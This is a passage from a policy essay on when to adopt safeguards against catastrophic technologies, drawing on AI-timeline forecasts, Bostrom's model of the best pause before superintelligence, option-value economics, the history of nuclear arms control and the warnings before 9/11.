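These inputs came from very few people. The median for relative likelihood came from eight estimates made after a discussion, and each of the other medians came from five estimates made without one. The guesses for relative future effort ranged from 1.4 to 30. The result of 3.3 falls to 0.12 with the lowest guess for every input and rises to 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that one person's estimates could favour the early scenario and another's the late one, and that the result depended heavily on the logarithmic assumption. He drew only the weak conclusion that early scenarios probably deserved more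 attention than they were getting. He suspected that people avoid early scenarios because they hate to look silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost always seem to have wasted the time.

### How the timing looks now

The likelihood estimate is now out of date. In 2015 nearly everyone agreed that AI was much more likely to come later than soon. More than half of Cotton-Barratt's 20 years have since passed, and forecasters now expect AI much sooner. Ord (2026) notes in *Broad Timelines* that the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. Ord's own median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival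 within five years.

That is roughly consistent with arrival before 2035 being as likely as arrival in the fifty years after it, which would make the likelihood ratio 1 instead of 0.22. With the other guesses unchanged, the direct-work calculation would give 15 and the growth calculation 3, so both would now favour the early scenario. But the other guesses must have changed too. Ord thinks that specialists in AI risk already lean heavily towards early arrival. If they have done twice as much work on the early problem as on the later one, the growth calculation gives 0.5 and favours the later problem again.

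Ord advises planning for the whole range of arrival dates. He warns ministers against picking whichever credible date suits them, and against waiting for the experts to agree, since that may not happen until the events are under way. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival. Specialists, however, may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. A book that needs five years to have an effect has a 1 in 5 chance of being too late, so it still has 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Direct work also has an advantage now, because fewer people are doing it than will be later.

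He also warns against plans that depend on the details of today's world. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, and American export controls may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. A safeguard designed around today's leaders and their suppliers could be poorly suited to those conditions.

For funders, the question is how quickly to spend their money. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who can buy research or influence over AI developers, or save and let the money grow. The best rate of spending was usually between 5% and 35% of capital a year, while they thought funders were spending 3% at most. This rate was highest when AI was likely to arrive around 2030 and was hard to make safe. A clear warning shortly before AI arrives also raised the best rate of early spending in their model,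 although it might seem like a reason to save. The inputs were largely their own guesses, and they published the model so that others could substitute different ones.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a more general method for valuing waiting, which goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of land when the development is irreversible and its future effects are uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version, with two periods and a decision in each.

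Suppose a dam would earn 10 in its first decade. In the second decade it will be worth either 60 more or 40 less than the untouched valley, with equal chances, and planners will learn which just before that decade begins. Building now is worth 10 + 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 20. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, because the planners will build only if the news is good. A planner who used the dam's average value for the second decade would value waiting at only 10 and wrongly build now. The difference of 20 between the two values of waiting is the option value, which is the value of the information that planners can use if they have kept the choice open.

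Option value doesn't always make waiting the right choice. If the dam earned 25 in the first decade, building now would be worth 35, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed otherwise. People also have to learn something by waiting. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the chance to learn as a necessary condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Sometimes people learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the coast of California, which a company can find only by drilling. The same can be true of safeguards, which is a reason to start early on a small scale. For example, a government may have to start screening DNA orders before it can find out which dangerous ones slip through.

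Adopting a safeguard and waiting to adopt one can both be irreversible. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, describes a policy that ends emissions of a lasting pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation puts the net value of adopting it now at $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because people will then know whether the harm per ton is half the present estimate or one and a half times as much. The result reverses if the pollutant breaks down by 1% a year instead of 2%, since the damage lasts longer and acting now becomes better by $162 million.

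### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a safeguard against a catastrophe. In this invented case, a danger that would do 100 units of harm has a 0.2 probability of appearing. An early safeguard costs 1 and has a 0.5 probability of fitting the danger, because its designers are nearsighted. A late safeguard costs 10 and always fits. People pay for it only if the danger appears, but by then they can put it in place only with probability q. There are three strategies:

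- Early only: the safeguard prevents an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units of harm and costs 1, which leaves 9.
- Wait: a late safeguard saves 100 − 10 = 90 if the danger appears and people can still act, so waiting is worth 0.2 × q × 90 = 18q.
- Early, with later repair: people start with the early safeguard and, if it doesn't fit, try the late one. The repair adds 0.2 × 0.5 × q × 90 = 9q, for a total of 9 + 9q.

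| Chance that a late safeguard is possible (q) | Early only | Wait | Early, with later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 14.4 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 | 18 |

Waiting is better than early action alone when q, the probability that a late safeguard will be possible, exceeds 0.5. But it is never better than early action that leaves room for repair, and the two are equal only when a late safeguard is certain to be possible. Even then, the early safeguard's 0.1 chance of avoiding the late cost of 10 makes up for its own cost.

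This depends on the early safeguard having a low cost. If it costs c instead of 1, early action with repair is worth 10 − c + 9q, which is more than waiting only when c is less than 10 − 9q. At a cost of 4, waiting is worth more once q passes two-thirds. The cost should include any useful research that the safeguard holds back, which might be the larger part. A worse fit also favors waiting. If the early safeguard still costs 1 but fits only a quarter of the time, waiting is worth more once q passes about 0.89.

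Lock-in can also reverse the result. An ill-fitting early rule may gain defenders, as Canada's ban on margarine did, or may persuade people that the problem has already been dealt with. Suppose the probability q that a late safeguard is possible is 0.8 if people wait, but a bad early rule makes repair less likely. Waiting is then worth 14.4, and early action is worth less than that if the chance of repair is below 0.6. If q is only 0.5, early action is never worse than waiting, even when lock-in rules out repair. Lock-in is therefore a stronger objection to early action on dangers that people could easily deal with later. The value of q varies with the technology.

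People can also spend money on raising q, the chance of late action. For someone who plans to wait, each 0.1 increase in q is worth 1.8, so it would make sense to pay 1 for a trained inspectorate that raised it by that much. The inspectorate would not need to guess the form of the danger in advance, which is the advantage Ord saw in building general resources first.

### When delay itself costs lives

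In the cases discussed so far, waiting does harm only if the danger appears. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying the technology itself does large and certain harm, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. His analysis counts only the interests of people alive now.

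In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately lengthens the average life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the probability of failure. This holds for any x below about 97%. If success would give people only 60 more years, the limit falls to 33%.

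The more useful model lets the risk that the launch kills everybody decline as safety research proceeds. Suppose this risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Delaying the first year removes about two percentage points of risk. But about 2.5% of people in the model die each year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which also comes to about two points. The best delay is therefore only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and the risk is still about 19% by then. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, to 11.3 years in this case with a 3% discount rate, while a better quality of life after success shortens it.

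The 2.5% figure is one divided by 40 years, and it overstates the loss from a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Using 0.8% instead in the model lowers the risk at which further delay stops being worthwhile from about 19% to about 6%. The right figure rises during a long delay because the same people age, but the difference is large for the short pauses that Bostrom mostly recommends.

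*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also describes a case in which the best time to pause is after developers have built the system but before they release it widely. Researchers can then study the actual system, so safety improves fastest in the first months, and the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that if a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one when they needed it. A pause could also push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Testing during a pause helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which is a reason to decide beforehand who those people will be.

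Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences, strongly objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that the analysis leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom acknowledges setting them aside, and cites his own 2003 finding that very long delays can be right for someone who counts future people and wants to lower existential risk. He also says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chose to publish first, and fears that policy-makers will take the results literally.

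The model also adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. Killing 96% of people so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept this, and Häggström doubts that most would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000. He thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. No procedure exists for asking them, and creating one would probably take years.

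## What does the history of nuclear arms control show?

In the worked example on timing, the choice between acting and waiting depended on q, the chance that a safeguard will still be possible once the danger is plain. Nobody can measure q for a technology that does not exist yet, but there is a record of more than eighty years for nuclear weapons. Scientists and governments tried to control them before the first bomb was built, during the four years when only one country had the bomb, and long after both superpowers had thousands.

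### Szilard's attempt at secrecy, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike two more atoms, and the energy released would multiply. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, partly because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard expected this response and predicted that many people would think it too early to act "until it will be too late to take any action". This is close to the dilemma Collingridge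 described in his book 45 years later.

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Whether a bomb was possible now depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on the question quiet, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

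Fermi dropped his opposition in March 1939, after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Under Szilard's scheme, physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Copies would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted it would work.

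Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact. They believed in open science, feared losing credit and funding, and expected nuclear power stations long before nuclear bombs. They also thought, wrongly, that the Washington group had already given the crucial fact to the press. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible to them. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. A single refusal was enough to defeat the scheme, which makes it an example of Sandberg's unilateralist curse.

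A second attempt at secrecy in 1940 went better. The American government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, but an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard held back his own paper on reactor design. Fermi lost his temper when asked to hide his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but kept it secret at Columbia's request. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon for reactors and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that suggested how to make plutonium. In June, after two Berkeley physicists innocently published the first step of the same process, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send every fission paper to a committee of physicists, and within weeks the censorship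 in America was complete.

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, who more cautiously concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Secrecy could also reveal that a project existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

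There was a real chance in 1939 to delay rivals, but physicists took only part of it, a year late. There was hardly any chance of preventing the bomb, because the discoveries behind it were scattered across laboratories in several countries and Szilard himself was helping to persuade Roosevelt to take the weapon seriously.

### The plans for international control, 1944–46

The next proposals were for treaties. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bohr met Churchill and then Roosevelt in 1944, a year before the first bomb test. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and to begin talks on what people then called the international control of atomic energy. He didn't explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away suspecting that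 Bohr was a security risk.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the government a more detailed warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would start no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. It argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for longer than that, and that a monopoly on uranium ore could not either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some of its own.

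They therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make it very hard for Americans to convince anyone that they wanted the weapon abolished. They also argued that if control was hopeless and a race was coming, the United States should delay revealing the bomb as long as possible to lengthen its lead. The committee advising President Truman considered the report later that month and decided that there was no alternative to using the bomb.

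The forecast was good. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had also told the government in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. Yet one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and too little industry to exploit it. People who understood the technology saw the danger clearly and said so in time, so nearsightedness in Ord's sense was not the main obstacle here.

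The most thorough plan came in March 1946 from a board of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former scientific head of the bomb laboratory. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, held that inspection alone would fail. The same plants serve power stations and bombs, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its owners intended. The report proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, own all uranium and thorium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Governments could do only the safe work, such as running power reactors on fuel from the authority. This would make inspection much easier, because any mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

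The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized those on its soil, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own. The United States would hand over its knowledge, its facilities and finally its bombs in stages.

The board mistakenly thought that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that made it useless for bombs and hard to purify. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and in April 1946 the State Department had to issue a press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), to answer public questions about how much safety denaturing offered. Without denaturing, the boundary between safe and dangerous work was much less clear than the plan required.

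Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan. In June 1946 Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He kept the authority but returned mining and refining to private companies. He also added swift punishment for violations, possibly including atomic attack, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order of events.

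| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Owned by the UN authority | Private, under licence or inspection | National |
| Plants that could make bomb material | Run by the UN authority | Run by the UN authority | National |
| Punishment | None specified | Swift, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws; veto kept |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |

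In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

### Could any version have been accepted?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. One cause was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had nothing to bargain with except American ignorance of its ore and its research. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both before the United States gave up anything.

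Verification created a second problem that better drafting could not have solved. The Americans needed thorough inspections to guard against surprise, but the Soviet Union would not have tolerated them because they would also have shown the Americans where to bomb.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb by August 1945 and opposed any foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Many American officials saw the bomb as their answer to the larger Soviet army, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that it hardly mattered, because the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which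 no country needed a vote to start.

Historians disagree about who was responsible and whether there was an earlier chance. Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch's plan may have been a deliberate propaganda ploy. Barton Bernstein thought that neither side would take the risks the other required. Martin Sherwin, who studied Bohr's campaign closely, took more seriously the possibility that approaching Moscow during the war would have led to a better result. Bohr's timing had advantages, because the two countries were still allies and the Soviet programme was small. But spies had already told Stalin about the American project, so a frank disclosure would have given him less than Bohr imagined. Nobody tried it, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they are working from a single case in which the Soviet side is poorly documented.

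Several large changes might have made control of nuclear weapons possible. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and left more accommodating successors, as the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated. American and Soviet leaders might have feared an arms race far more than they did. Or the two countries might have had equal nuclear and conventional forces, so that equal limits would have seemed fair.

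The last of these complicates the argument for acting early. In 1946 there were few nuclear weapons and no industry depended on them yet, so the technology was easy to restrict. But the United States was far ahead and expected to stay there, so it had little reason to bargain, while the Soviet Union had good reason to catch up before negotiating. The LessWrong essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* dates the closing of the window to the Soviet test of 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe's evidence suggests that it had closed by the middle of 1946, if it was ever open, and that technical progress had little to do with it.

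The idea of a closing window also appealed to people who wanted to use force. In 1947 James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, called the period before any rival could attack America "our years of opportunity". Several generals favoured a preventive strike, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war. Truman did not attempt a strike. The public was tired of fighting, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and its planners did not know where the Soviet plants were.

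### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first important limits came only after the two arsenals had grown from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because of disagreement over inspections, the same problem that had troubled Baruch. The Americans wanted seven visits a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government offered two or three. Each country could detect tests in the air from outside the other's borders, so a ban on those needed no visits. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but testing continued underground and the arms race went on.

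The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aimed to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build any. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments had founded the agency in 1957 as a much weaker version of the authority Baruch had proposed. It owns no mines and runs no enrichment plants. Its inspectors check that nobody has diverted material from plants that the Acheson–Lilienthal board thought too dangerous for individual countries to run.

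International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons largely by accounting. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg, it should have 520 kg left. Inspectors count what is there, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it between visits. If they find 510 kg, the missing 10 kg is serious, because the agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. The method is less effective at bigger plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

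Accounting also misses whatever a government fails to declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a large secret programme. The agency then drew up stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites and take dust samples, but countries can choose whether to accept these rules. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

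Even so, far fewer countries have the bomb than informed people expected. President Kennedy predicted perhaps 25 nuclear-armed states by the end of the 1970s (Beard and Bronson, 2023, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*). In 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought it realistic to expect at least eight new ones within ten years. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and nine have them today because South Africa dismantled its own. By some estimates, as many as 56 states have at some time been able to start a weapons programme.

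Beard and Bronson give part of the credit to treaties and to the scientists and campaigners behind them. The gap between forecast and outcome doesn't show how much credit they deserve, because the forecasts may have been too high, and American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a reason not to build bombs. But a government considering a bomb is more likely to hold back if it can check that its neighbours are doing the same, and only the treaties' inspections make it possible to check.

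### Multiple warheads, 1969–72

The clearest missed chance came while the treaty was entering into force. In the late 1960s American engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. When both sides have these multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, each has a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys only 500 silos. With three per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and have 333 left.

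The United States began flight tests of its new multiple-warhead missiles in August 1968. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969, before the United States had deployed any of these missiles and before the Soviet Union had tested any. A ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to verify, since radars and ships can follow a test from a distance, and no military would rely on a system it had not tested. A ban on deployment alone was much harder to verify, because satellites can count silos but not the warheads inside each missile.

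In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, with no inspections. A test ban would have left the Americans with nearly finished technology and the Soviet Union with none. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and the Americans would have had no way to check compliance. Many in Washington didn't want a ban anyway, because MIRVs were a cheap way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and American planners expected to stay ahead.

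The US Senate had voted 72 to 6 for a mutual halt with the Soviet Union, but the United States began deploying missiles with three warheads each in June 1970. When the two countries signed their agreement in 1972, they froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. They also agreed to restrict missile defences, which removed the main official reason for multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) two years after the United States had started deploying them. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973. The number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the 1970s, while the number of missiles hardly increased.

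This chance looks more real than the one in 1946. The rivals were roughly equal and already negotiating, the technology was unfinished, and there was a stage when each side could check on the other. A ban would still have required the Americans to stop testing early, perhaps in 1968, when they had the least reason to do so. Henry Kissinger, who directed American policy in the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs before it arrived.

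Later negotiators had to work around the result. In 1972, the year of the first SALT agreement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered the plan's failure in 1946 as a lesson for the second round of talks. Those talks ended in 1979 with a treaty that capped missiles able to carry multiple warheads at 1,200, far too high a limit to remove the danger. The Senate never ratified it. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, makes the fair point that the SALT agreements did not reduce arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that did.

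### The cuts at the end of the Cold War

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, then fell faster than almost anyone had thought possible. At their Geneva summit in 1985, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The following year, in Reykjavik, they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plans for missile defence. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, the declaration helped create the conditions for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and for START I, a 1991 treaty that made deep cuts in long-range weapons. Gorbachev also accepted inspections on Soviet territory, which Stalin would never have allowed.

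The collapse of the Soviet Union at the end of 1991 made much more arms control possible for a few years. That September, President George H. W. Bush had announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded in kind within about a week, without a treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited thousands of Soviet weapons, sent them all to Russia by 1996. American money helped destroy missiles and secure bomb material against theft.

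Governments used this opening much more to reduce the number of weapons than to make lasting rules. START II, which Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, undoing the mistake of 1970. The Russian parliament delayed it for years amid anger over NATO expansion, then approved it on the condition that the 1972 limits on missile defence stayed in place. The United States abandoned those limits in 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and the American Senate voted it down in 1999. In both countries, politicians were under less pressure to finish the work because the sense of danger had faded.

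The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads and China has more than 600, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. The other six nuclear states have about 1,000 in total. This brings the world total to roughly 12,000, more than 80% below its Cold War peak. Some of the American and Russian warheads are retired and awaiting dismantlement.

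Late control was therefore possible, and on a very large scale. The opportunity came from a change of leadership in Moscow forty years after Hiroshima, when the technology was old and entrenched. But the world had to survive until then. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 had been 61%, though they doubt that anyone can know. In the terms of the worked example, q may have been high for nuclear weapons, but waiting meant decades of exposure to the danger.

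### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The 2010 treaty allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Both governments said they were still observing the limits, but by then neither could check properly.

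Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer and called for a new treaty that would include China. An American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, because it ignored China's build-up and Russia's short-range weapons. The argument has some merit, since China's arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020 and may reach 1,000 warheads by 2030. But ending the limits on Russia did not restrain China, and it removed the inspection framework that a wider treaty could have built on.

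The US and Russian governments agreed in February that they should start talks soon. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that the talks should already have begun, since they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. They repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev declaration and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and did not mention negotiations to reduce weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

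China says the United States and Russia must first make substantial cuts. As in 1946, a country that is behind won't accept limits until it has caught up or the countries ahead have reduced their arsenals. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* quotes Trump on the other half of the problem: "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

### What made control possible

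The controls that worked all relied on physical facts about the bomb, most importantly the scarcity of bomb material. Groves tried to corner the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore and failed, as Franck and colleagues had warned, because the ore is too common. It is easier to control the next stage, where a country has to separate uranium-235 from almost identical atoms or breed plutonium in a reactor and extract it. The first American plants for this were among the largest industrial works in the world. Inspectors can find such plants, count what goes in and out, and put cameras on the doors.

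Technical progress has weakened this advantage but not eliminated it. A modern centrifuge plant uses a small fraction of the space and electricity that early enrichment plants did, so a government can hide one in an ordinary-looking building or under a mountain. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to several countries. Suppliers and inspectors can still watch for the special steels, motors and valves that centrifuges require, but this is harder than it was in 1970.

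Nuclear arms control was easier because missiles and tests could be detected from a distance. Satellites could count silos, and instruments abroad could pick up an explosion. Limits on things that couldn't be seen from outside, such as the number of warheads on a missile, usually had to wait until both governments would accept inspectors. It also helped that additional weapons eventually brought little benefit. A country that is sure it can retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can accept a ceiling without giving up much.

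Very little of this holds for software. Anyone with a copy of a program can make another in minutes, and no inspector can be sure that a government has deleted the last one. Building the most powerful AI systems does take large data centres full of specialised chips, which resemble enrichment plants more closely, but the finished system is a file that can be copied. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies develop most AI, that it already has great economic value, and that there is no obvious level beyond which more of it stops being useful to a state. A ceiling on AI would therefore require governments and companies to give up much more than the nuclear powers did when they stopped adding warheads.

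Biology is harder still to safeguard in one respect, because the dangerous material reproduces. Plutonium does not, so a laboratory can discover that 10 kg, enough for a bomb, is missing by weighing what remains. A technician who takes a trace of virus from a freezer leaves the stock looking unchanged, and can grow any amount from it with equipment that hospitals and vaccine makers use every day.

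## What does experience with terrorism show?

Arms control works on governments, which have territory to inspect and something to lose. Terrorist groups have little of either, so the usual safeguard against them is a barrier, such as a lock, a border check or a stronger door. In aviation, governments put up most of these barriers after attacks, but they began securing nuclear material before any terrorist group is known to have obtained enough for a bomb.

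### The warnings before 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, members of Osama bin Laden's group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people, most of them by flying into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Until then, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, according to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter in the 2004 report of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry. Anyone judging the risk by those earlier deaths would have thought it small.

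Before September 11, 2001, several officials had imagined terrorists using a plane as a weapon. In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden's followers might try. They judged it unlikely, because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in 1998 about a stolen jet full of explosives heading for Washington. The exercise did not settle who would order fighters to stop the jet.

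The warnings of 2001 were more urgent but less specific. The president's daily intelligence briefs carried more than 40 articles about bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, another chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. Most of the threats seemed to be aimed at targets abroad, where the government did act. Navy ships left port in Bahrain, and operations against suspected cells in 20 countries may have prevented attacks on two or three American embassies. Inside the United States, according to the same chapter, the agencies "never mobilized".

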